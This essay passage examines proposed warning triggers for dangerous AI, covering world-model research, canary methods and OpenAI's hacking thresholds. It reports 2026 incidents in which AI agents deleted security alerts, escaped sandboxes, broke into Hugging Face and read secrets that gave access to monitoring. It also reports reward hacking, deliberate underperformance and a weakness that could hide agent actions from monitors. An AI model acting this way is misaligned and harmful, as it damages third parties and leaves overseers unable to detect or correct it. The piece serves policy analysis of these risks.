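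Generated simulations can look convincing but get the physics wrong. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes. To test whether video generators learn physical laws, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained some on simple animations of moving and colliding shapes ("How Far Is Video Generation from World Model", 2024). The generators predicted familiar kinds of motion well but failed at speeds outside the range in their training data. They seemed to copy the nearest training example, and matched it by colour more than by shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

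### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for internal representations comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In "Emergent World Representations" (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games, each a list of randomly chosen legal moves such as "E3, D3". They did not give the model the rules or any sign that there was a board.

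The model learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. The new copy made an illegal move 0.02% of the time when tested only on the excluded games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the first network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe trained in the same way on a network that hadn't been trained.

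A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had flipped. If the model was using the information, its moves should then fit the altered board. They almost always did, even for boards that no real game could produce. The model averaged about 0.1 wrong predictions per board, compared with more than 2.5 without the change.

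The Othello result is good evidence against the claim that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn nothing except surface patterns. It is weaker evidence that such a system can learn a model of the real world, because Othello has just 64 squares and fixed rules, and each list of moves contains everything needed to reconstruct the board.

### Good directions from a bad map

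Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a harder test in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024). They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the models produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time and usually found a valid route.

The researchers then checked whether the models' answers fitted any consistent map. If two routes end at the same corner, and both passengers are going to the same place, exactly the same continuations should be possible:

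same corner, same destination → same set of legal continuations.

Routes that end at different corners should usually allow different continuations. The models' answers often broke both rules. When the researchers drew the map that the answers implied, it contained streets that did not exist, some passing over other streets at impossible angles.

The faulty map hardly mattered until the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours. One model's success rate then fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A taxi driver who knows the city can go around a closed street because she knows how the other streets connect. The model had learned which turns usually follow which, which was little help once it left the usual routes.

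Vafa and colleagues applied the same checks to Othello. A model trained on random games passed, which supports Li and colleagues' result, but a model trained on championship games failed. Good players avoid bad moves, so championship games cover a much smaller part of what the rules allow. Two networks of the same design can therefore make mostly legal Othello moves while only one of them represents the board consistently.

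A 2025 study by Vafa and others, "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", moved from streets to planets. The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a force between two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers retrained the model to predict forces and looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one group of solar systems to another.

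Newton's law is valuable because it applies to problems other than the one it came from. An engineer can use it to send a probe to Mars, but a system that can only predict a planet's path can't help her calculate how much fuel the probe needs. For this reason, Vafa and his co-authors judge whether a system has a world model by how well it learns new tasks that depend on the same underlying facts.

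They also tested Othello models this way and found that the models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as alike, even when the discs were in different places. This helps explain why a system can pass one test and fail another. Training rewards a network for distinguishing situations when the difference affects its next prediction. A researcher with a probe and plenty of examples may still be able to recover the whole board, but a network learning a new task from a few examples relies mainly on the distinctions that mattered in its original training.

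A government that chose Li and colleagues' probe as its test would have seen the trigger met in 2022, while one that chose the orbit test would still have been waiting in the summer of 2025. Both tests are well designed, but they have little to do with whether a system can break into a bank's computers. An attacker can often recover from a mistake by trying again, so a model with a faulty map of the network might still get in.

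### A theorem about capable agents

In "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved mathematically that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to know what probability the robot assigns to a push opening the door. She lets the robot choose between two goals for its next 50 pushes. It can aim to open the door at most 10 times or more than 10 times. A capable robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. She repeats the offer with 11, 12 and so on in place of 10. If the robot switches to the "at most" goal at about 35, its behaviour implies a probability of roughly 35 ÷ 50 = 70%.

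The accuracy of this method depends on how capable the agent is. Let P be the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Let n be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a true probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.2 that handles goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within

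√[0.5 ÷ (50 × 0.8)] ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. If it handles goals of 201 steps, the error is at most about 6 points. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only ever looks one step ahead need not contain such a model.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also do well on every goal of the kind considered, up to the stated length. A hospital or a stock market meets none of the conditions on the environment. It is also unclear whether any LLM agent is reliable enough over a wide enough range of goals for the theorem to apply.

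The theorem supports LeCun's view that general intelligence needs a world model, but it is much less useful for someone who wants to treat world models as a warning sign. An agent that is good at many long tasks already has a model of the environment in which it performs them, whether or not its designers built one as a separate component. Looking for the world model would therefore give no earlier warning than watching what the agent can do, which is much easier to observe. The formula also has no natural threshold, since the model gradually becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

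### What JEPA systems can do

Planning modules remain least proven in the physical world. In June 2025 LeCun's former team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system based on the architecture described earlier. The team trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, and used it to control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of those recordings. The system was given a photograph of the desired result, predicted the effects of different movements, and chose the one predicted to come closest to the photograph.

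It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. These are good results for so little robot data. But the researchers had to supply photographs of intermediate stages as well as the finished job, and the system was sensitive to where they put the camera. In March 2026 LeCun and others described LeWorldModel, a far smaller system with about 15 million adjustable numbers, which learned directly from images and could plan simple tasks such as pushing a block into position.

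Robot tasks suit triggers in one respect, because their results are hard to fake. A company could set a clear standard, such as clearing the tables in 100 unfamiliar kitchens without breaking anything. That would be a sensible trigger for dangers that involve machines moving among people, but a poor one for cyberattacks. When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking in September 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether such models have world models.

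### Choosing canaries by what they unlock

People usually propose common sense and world models as triggers because AI's lack of them is striking. Cremer and Whittlestone's "Artificial Canaries" (2021) sets out a method for finding abilities that would make many others possible.

The first step is to list milestones on the way to some important event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of methods they use every day, rather than directly about what AGI will require, because nobody is an expert on that. They also advise asking psychologists which human abilities they find missing in machines. The researchers can then turn each limit into a milestone.

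Next, a group of experts draws a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would help progress on B. In such a graph of a child's education, "reading" would have arrows to history, law and following a recipe, while "tying shoelaces" would have hardly any.

Finally, the group chooses the milestones with the most outgoing arrows as canaries. It can also choose bottlenecks, which are milestones that lie on the only path to several others.

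Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, using the limitations named in Cremer's 25 interviews. They found three candidates:

- representations that allow variable-binding: the ability to form separate, reusable symbols, so that a system that learns "X is taller than Y" can apply it to any two people or buildings
- flexible memory: the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant and use it again
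- positing unobservables: the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen in a scene, such as a person's intentions

Common sense was one of the 34 milestones in Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 workshop paper, but it was not among the canaries. By their method, it looks more like a result of other advances than a cause of them. That version had only two candidate canaries, and positing unobservables was added later, so the list was sensitive to how two people drew the arrows on their map. They admit that they drew the map without the group of experts their method requires, and they call it far from definitive.

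Later progress allows a rough check of the map, which had arrows from variable-binding to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. AI has since become very good at grammar and mathematical proofs. Either language models acquired something like variable-binding without anyone announcing it, or they found another way to the same abilities. Either way, people did not see AI achieve variable-binding, take it as a warning, and prepare for what came next.

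Flexible memory has worked better as a trigger. Cremer and Whittlestone drew an arrow from it to coping with irregular environments where feedback is slow, because an agent there has to remember what it did and what happened. The ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier fit this well, since scores rose sharply when models could keep their reasoning from one move to the next. Cremer and Whittlestone also drew an arrow from flexible memory to continual learning, which LLMs still do poorly.

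Uncertainty about the map led them to recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary. They would rather spend slightly too much on watching milestones that turn out not to matter than miss an important one. Suppose that tracking a milestone costs a government $200,000 a year, and that missing a real warning would cost it $1 billion. Tracking is then worthwhile if the chance of a real warning that year is more than

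$200,000 ÷ $1 billion = 0.02%.

This reasoning supports a low threshold for monitoring, research and public debate, the responses Cremer and Whittlestone mostly have in mind. They want warning signs to give citizens time to discuss a technology, and a say in how it develops, before companies have made the decisions. The same reasoning doesn't justify a low threshold for every response. If a canary triggered a pause that cost $50 billion, a false alarm would be a serious matter.

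The method can also start from a harm, as in the other example, election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One likely answer was that voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot, so progress in AI's conversational ability would be worth watching. This makes the method similar to the dangerous-capability triggers that AI companies now use, but the canary would come earlier, while the harmful ability was still incomplete.

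Both uses of the method rely on a delay between the canary and the abilities it unlocks. The map shows only that one ability helps with another, so a reader cannot tell from it how long there is to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress, and suggest that later versions of the map include time estimates. Canaries with many outgoing arrows are the most likely to leave little time, because they make so much possible at once.

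### How the candidates compare

Continual learning may be a better trigger than common sense or world models, because if a model kept learning after its release, last month's safety test would describe an earlier version of it. A regulator could reasonably require repeated testing as soon as anyone sold such a model. The ability is hard to measure, mainly because a model with good notes can appear to have it, as the puzzle games showed.

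Dangerous capabilities have an advantage as triggers because a test can measure something close to the harm itself. They give as much warning as the safety margin a company builds in. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and several would change for a different danger.

| Candidate | Definition people accept | Test that resists shortcuts | Arrival before the danger | Enough warning time |
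|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Poor: people disagree about what it includes and what score would count | Poor: machines passed the Winograd test without convincing its designers | Poor for cyberattacks; unclear for loss of control | Unknown; scores on Winograd schemas went from near guessing to 90% in about a year |
| World models | Poor: the term has at least three meanings | Mixed: robot tasks are hard to fake, but tests of internal representations disagree | Poor for cyberattacks; better for dangers from robots | Unknown; a capable agent may already have one |
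| Continual learning | Fair: most researchers agree on the basic idea | Fair: testers must separate learning from good note-taking | Poor for cyberattacks; fair for systems that change after their safety tests | Unknown; possibly short, because companies could add it to models that are already capable |
| Dangerous capabilities | Fair: the harm is clear, but words such as "meaningful" are not | Fair: trials can come close to the real task, but a model may underperform on purpose | Good, if the trigger is set below the dangerous level and testing itself is secure | Fair for withholding a model; poor for new laws and unsolved research |

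## How much warning have triggers given, and were they acted on?

Premise 4 of the argument for delay is that enough time will remain to prepare once a trigger appears. The best test of this premise so far is OpenAI's threshold for hacking, because the company announced what it believed about its models as they approached and then crossed the threshold.

### Seven months from High to Critical

The first warning came in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety document for a programming model it released in November 2025. OpenAI judged the model below its High level for hacking but expected later models to cross that level in the near future.

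Less than three months later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each took three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It set a "canary threshold" for each skill. A model that failed any of them was below High, but passing all three didn't prove that it was High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was High but couldn't rule it out, so it turned on the safeguards.

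The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex broke into 12 of 15 practice networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI counted a network as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded only 10% of the time would still have passed with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

This is a generous standard, but a real attacker can also try 16 times. The same model solved none of a harder set of attacks designed by Irregular, a security firm.

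The next announcements concerned Astra, the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Days since 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | It treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | 0 |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 183 |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | 208 |
| 3 September | It starts to release Astra, with limits on hacking | 210 |

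If High is the trigger and Critical is the danger, the warning time was 208 days. The actual interval may have been shorter, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not really have been High in February, and Astra may have had Critical abilities for some time before anybody tested for them. OpenAI had only 25 days between first suspecting that Astra was Critical and deciding that it was.

OpenAI did a good deal in those seven months. In February it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, watched accounts for signs of an attack and required people who often used its riskier functions to prove their identity. It also gave some open-source projects free use of a tool that looks for security flaws. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and that it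 had begun monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Later that month it estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

The protections against misuse improved too. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Someone who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would still succeed at least once with a probability of

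1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that blocks dangerous answers and staff who close suspicious accounts. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, so OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

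People outside the company had less time. A hospital's security manager who read the August announcement on the day it appeared had 27 days before the first customers got the model. The limits on hacking gave her more time, but only until a competitor released a similar model without such limits.

### Trends in hacking and in AI research

A trend can give an earlier warning than a threshold, because it shows roughly when the threshold will arrive. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

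Suppose a government wanted to finish its defences before models could complete tasks eight times as long as they could at the time. That is three doublings. With the November estimate it would have

3 × 8 = 24 months,

and with the February estimate

3 × 4.7 ≈ 14 months.

So a two-year programme that looked just about feasible in November would have looked ten months too slow by February, with most of its budget still unspent. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

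AISI also runs simulated attacks. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and starts with the intruder already inside a company's network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI said that two years earlier the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks. In later tests Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, and a practice network is easier to attack than a real one whose owners are watching. Still, Britain's government had a published measurement from its own experts months before OpenAI called a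 model Critical.

Anthropic has published the best figures on AI's ability to do AI research, which could shorten the warning time for every other ability. In September 2026 the company announced that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution. It had also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

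These findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude's share would have to reach 50%. The calculation is crude, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and people still have to supervise. But it shows why the pace is a late signal. A government that waited for a sustained doubling would have ignored the whole rise from 1% to 26%, which took six months, and by the time it was sure that the doubling had lasted, it would have been dealing with faster progress for months. Claude's share of the work is less important in itself, but it would make a better canary.

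### A precaution in biology and a trial that found little

Triggers can also go off too early. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High for biological weapons. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the system could do what the threshold described, and the same was true for hacking seven months later.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested models of that generation in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the ordinary internet. Everyone attempted a series of tasks that together resembled skilled work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not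 statistically significant.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped, so it doesn't show that OpenAI raised a false alarm. So few people succeeded in either group that, by a rough calculation, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.6.

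AISI found a much larger effect on a different task. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). The two results are compatible, because much of the skill in lab work is manual and a person with good written instructions can still fail. GPT-5.3-Codex had similarly uneven results in OpenAI's own tests. It beat the typical expert on questions about what had gone wrong in a virology experiment, but did worse than the typical expert at correcting errors in written laboratory procedures.

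The precaution was reasonable because OpenAI had to decide in July 2025, while the trial was still running. A doctor may keep a patient with chest pain in hospital overnight until a blood test rules out a heart attack. She was right to keep him even if the test comes back clear, but she would be wrong to keep him for a month. Similarly, a precaution needs a set date for reviewing the evidence. The null result was reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. As an example of the evidence dilemma, it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

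### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test of premise 4, because the harm was real. OpenAI had seen related behaviour as early as February. In one of its practice attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts, then used a fault in the test to delete them. After engineers fixed the fault, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI published all this in the model's system card, calling the behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

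In late May an OpenAI team saw models reach the open internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents communicating in an unauthorised way. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, 14 days after the alert.

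Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned only a week after the event that its own agents were responsible. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of which gave access to the company's security monitoring.

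About six weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the attack. That was enough time to stop the evaluation, which would have taken minutes, but not to build an environment that OpenAI trusted enough for its most advanced models. The company began containing the agents on 20 July and did not resume full training under its new safeguards until 1 October, 73 days later.

The break-in also happened before OpenAI's strictest rule applied, which required safeguards throughout development once a model reached the Critical level. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part. Within weeks the company was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). European law may have had a similar gap. The Next Web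 notes that European rules on reporting incidents may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### Leaky sandboxes or dangerous agents

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the year's incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He told Forlini that OpenAI's sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside, were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and he thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's managers responsible.

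Much of this is right. OpenAI had told its agents to find and exploit flaws, the environment did have holes, and the company has admitted that it could have responded earlier. The damage was also far below the billions of dollars that Karnofsky had in mind when he proposed his triggers. LeCun could say that he always expected safety to improve this way, through small failures that engineers study and correct.

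His explanation, which blames people rather than the machines, fits less well with what he said three years earlier. In June 2023 he dismissed the idea that people might accidentally build an AI they could not control, saying they were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023)). This plan for safety relied on people to test systems well, so it is no longer reassuring if many of the leading companies can't build a good sandbox, as he now believes.

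OpenAI puts more of the blame on the agents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. By this account, it had trained its agents badly as well as failing to secure them. In one training exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward for finishing the task.

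A later experiment helps to separate the two explanations. OpenAI put models into simulations of the original test, gave them its hardest tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to use those routes in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This difference suggests that training matters as well as the leaky sandbox, because two capable models in the same sandbox should otherwise have behaved similarly. But OpenAI designed the experiment after the incident and ran it on a model that it wanted to sell, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

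Better sandboxes proved hard to build. In September, after OpenAI had spent two months working on security, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to escape its improved environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

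LeCun can fairly answer that careful engineers found these holes and closed them. But a sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next, so its builders have to keep improving it as models get better at escaping. This supports starting security work before a dangerous model exists, even if LeCun is right about what went wrong. The incident also counts against premise 2 at a modest scale. Agents that LeCun considers far from human intelligence broke into another company, and they didn't need common sense or a model of the physical world to do it. The break-in does not show whether such agents could cause a catastrophe.

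### Who slowed down, and for how long

Companies responded to these events, mostly with short pauses. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced that Astra was Critical.

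In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests with outside partners, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The September escape led to a broader stop. From 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. On 28 September, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. People who trust developers to stop in time hope to see decisions like this, because the company found a problem before release and gave up a product it could have sold.

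OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, the public had no way of knowing whether the pause was still in force, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would have had the same problem.

Besides changing its schedule, OpenAI now has its agents practise on a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so testing them can be riskier than using the finished product. During the pause, OpenAI's agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a tool that many web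 servers use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without realising that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, which they have now done.

The two general stops lasted 25 days in total, which was long enough to rebuild a company's test environments but much too short to pass a law, train inspectors or solve a research problem. They also depended on one company's judgement. Astra reached customers less than eight weeks after the break-in.

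Anthropic had meanwhile dropped the strongest promise of this kind, its 2023 pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready. Under a new version of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change came 19 days after OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking. Like OpenAI's escape clause, the new condition removes the promise during a close race, when people most need it.

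Anthropic still paused some work in August, though no pledge required it to. The pause was a small sacrifice compared with stopping development of its next model while competitors continued, so it doesn't show what the company would do if it had much more to lose.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps as a way out of the AI race: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments that have not agreed to them.

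A pilot earlier in 2026 suggests that the evaluators would be useful. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that one could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

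The US government's main response was the White House accord of 29 September, which Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it against a company that decides to release a dangerous model, though it may make refusing an audit embarrassing.

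### Too late, disputed or ignored

The warnings of 2026 failed in different ways, and a remedy for one would not have fixed the others.

OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face too late. Faster detection would have helped, but more time between the trigger and the danger would not, because nobody at the company knew anything was happening. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. The weakness that METR and Redwood found shows that monitoring has limits. A model can also hide an ability before anyone tries to catch it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its use.

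The June alert was different because the tool worked and people looked at what it had found. They had the authority to stop the evaluation but chose not to, and so missed the easiest chance to prevent the break-in. Their decision is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because suspicious activity is common in a test that asks agents to behave like hackers, and staff who stopped a test at every alert would finish very few. In June, someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI has since changed this, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

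A company can quickly set a rule for its staff that says in advance what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. A government would need a law to do the same, and the United States has no such federal law. When OpenAI announced that a model was Critical, it was still up to the company to decide what to do next.

Disagreement is the hardest of these problems to fix. The break-in was widely known by September, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. LeCun and Amodei had the same facts and drew opposite conclusions. Neither faster monitoring nor a rule about pausing would have brought them closer, because they disagree about whether the problem was the agents or the people responsible for containing them. They could, however, agree on an experiment before seeing its result. LeCun could specify a sandbox standard he considers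 competent, and outside evaluators could then test whether the strongest models escape from it. People who fear the models would have reason to worry less about this particular danger if none escaped, and LeCun would have to explain any escape without blaming the sandbox.

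## Is research worth doing before the design is known?

The early signs of the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI about six weeks' warning, which was enough time to stop a test but far too little to solve a research problem. Starting research sooner would help only if work done before the missing abilities appear is useful, and premise 5 of the argument for delay is that such work is mostly wasted. LeCun makes the same point by comparing it to making turbojets safe in 1930.

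### What loses value by waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), accepts much of this objection, although he wants more work on threats to humanity's survival. He writes that people are nearsighted about time, so a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or even that she could have done more good in policy. If she had waited, she would have known more when she chose her topic and had better tools.

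Other kinds of work lose value when delayed. If a field is training the wrong kind of specialist, it gains more from finding out in the first year than in the tenth. A person who learns a skill at 20 can use it for longer than someone who learns it at 60. Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting others to a cause could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has steps that must be done in order, so adding people near the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of two years at most.

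He guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while building the field or improving its direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing on the field's direction and growth for about a decade and leaving most of the specific research until afterwards.

This is a better argument for waiting than the turbojet comparison because it includes a plan for the meantime and a rough date for ending the wait, though that date has passed. Ord was relying on a survey in which experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave 2038 as his own median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate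 of technological progress. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly moved in twelve years, and the time left has roughly halved.

Ord also allowed for some specific research from the start. Somebody has to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Academics are more likely to join a field that has results, since a doctoral student can't write a thesis on the general importance of a subject. Building a field is therefore hard to separate from doing its research.

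Slow projects can be worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive soon. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. A book or research programme that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, according to *Broad Timelines*, Forethought's edition of his essay. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

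### Working on the less likely case

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a reason to do more specific research early. Thousands of people not yet born can work on making AGI safe if it comes in fifty years, but only people working now can help if it comes in ten.

He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years ahead. His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 to 20 years of work then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth more where the total is small. With S for soon and L for later, the relative value of an extra year is

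value(S) ÷ value(L) = (p(S) ÷ p(L)) × (n(S) ÷ n(L)) × (r(L) ÷ r(S)),

where p is the probability of each case, n is how well work done now would fit the eventual problem, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute in Oxford. The medians give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

By these figures, work on the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

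A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work tomorrow, as Ord expects. An extra year of work then matters more where less has been done, and the median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

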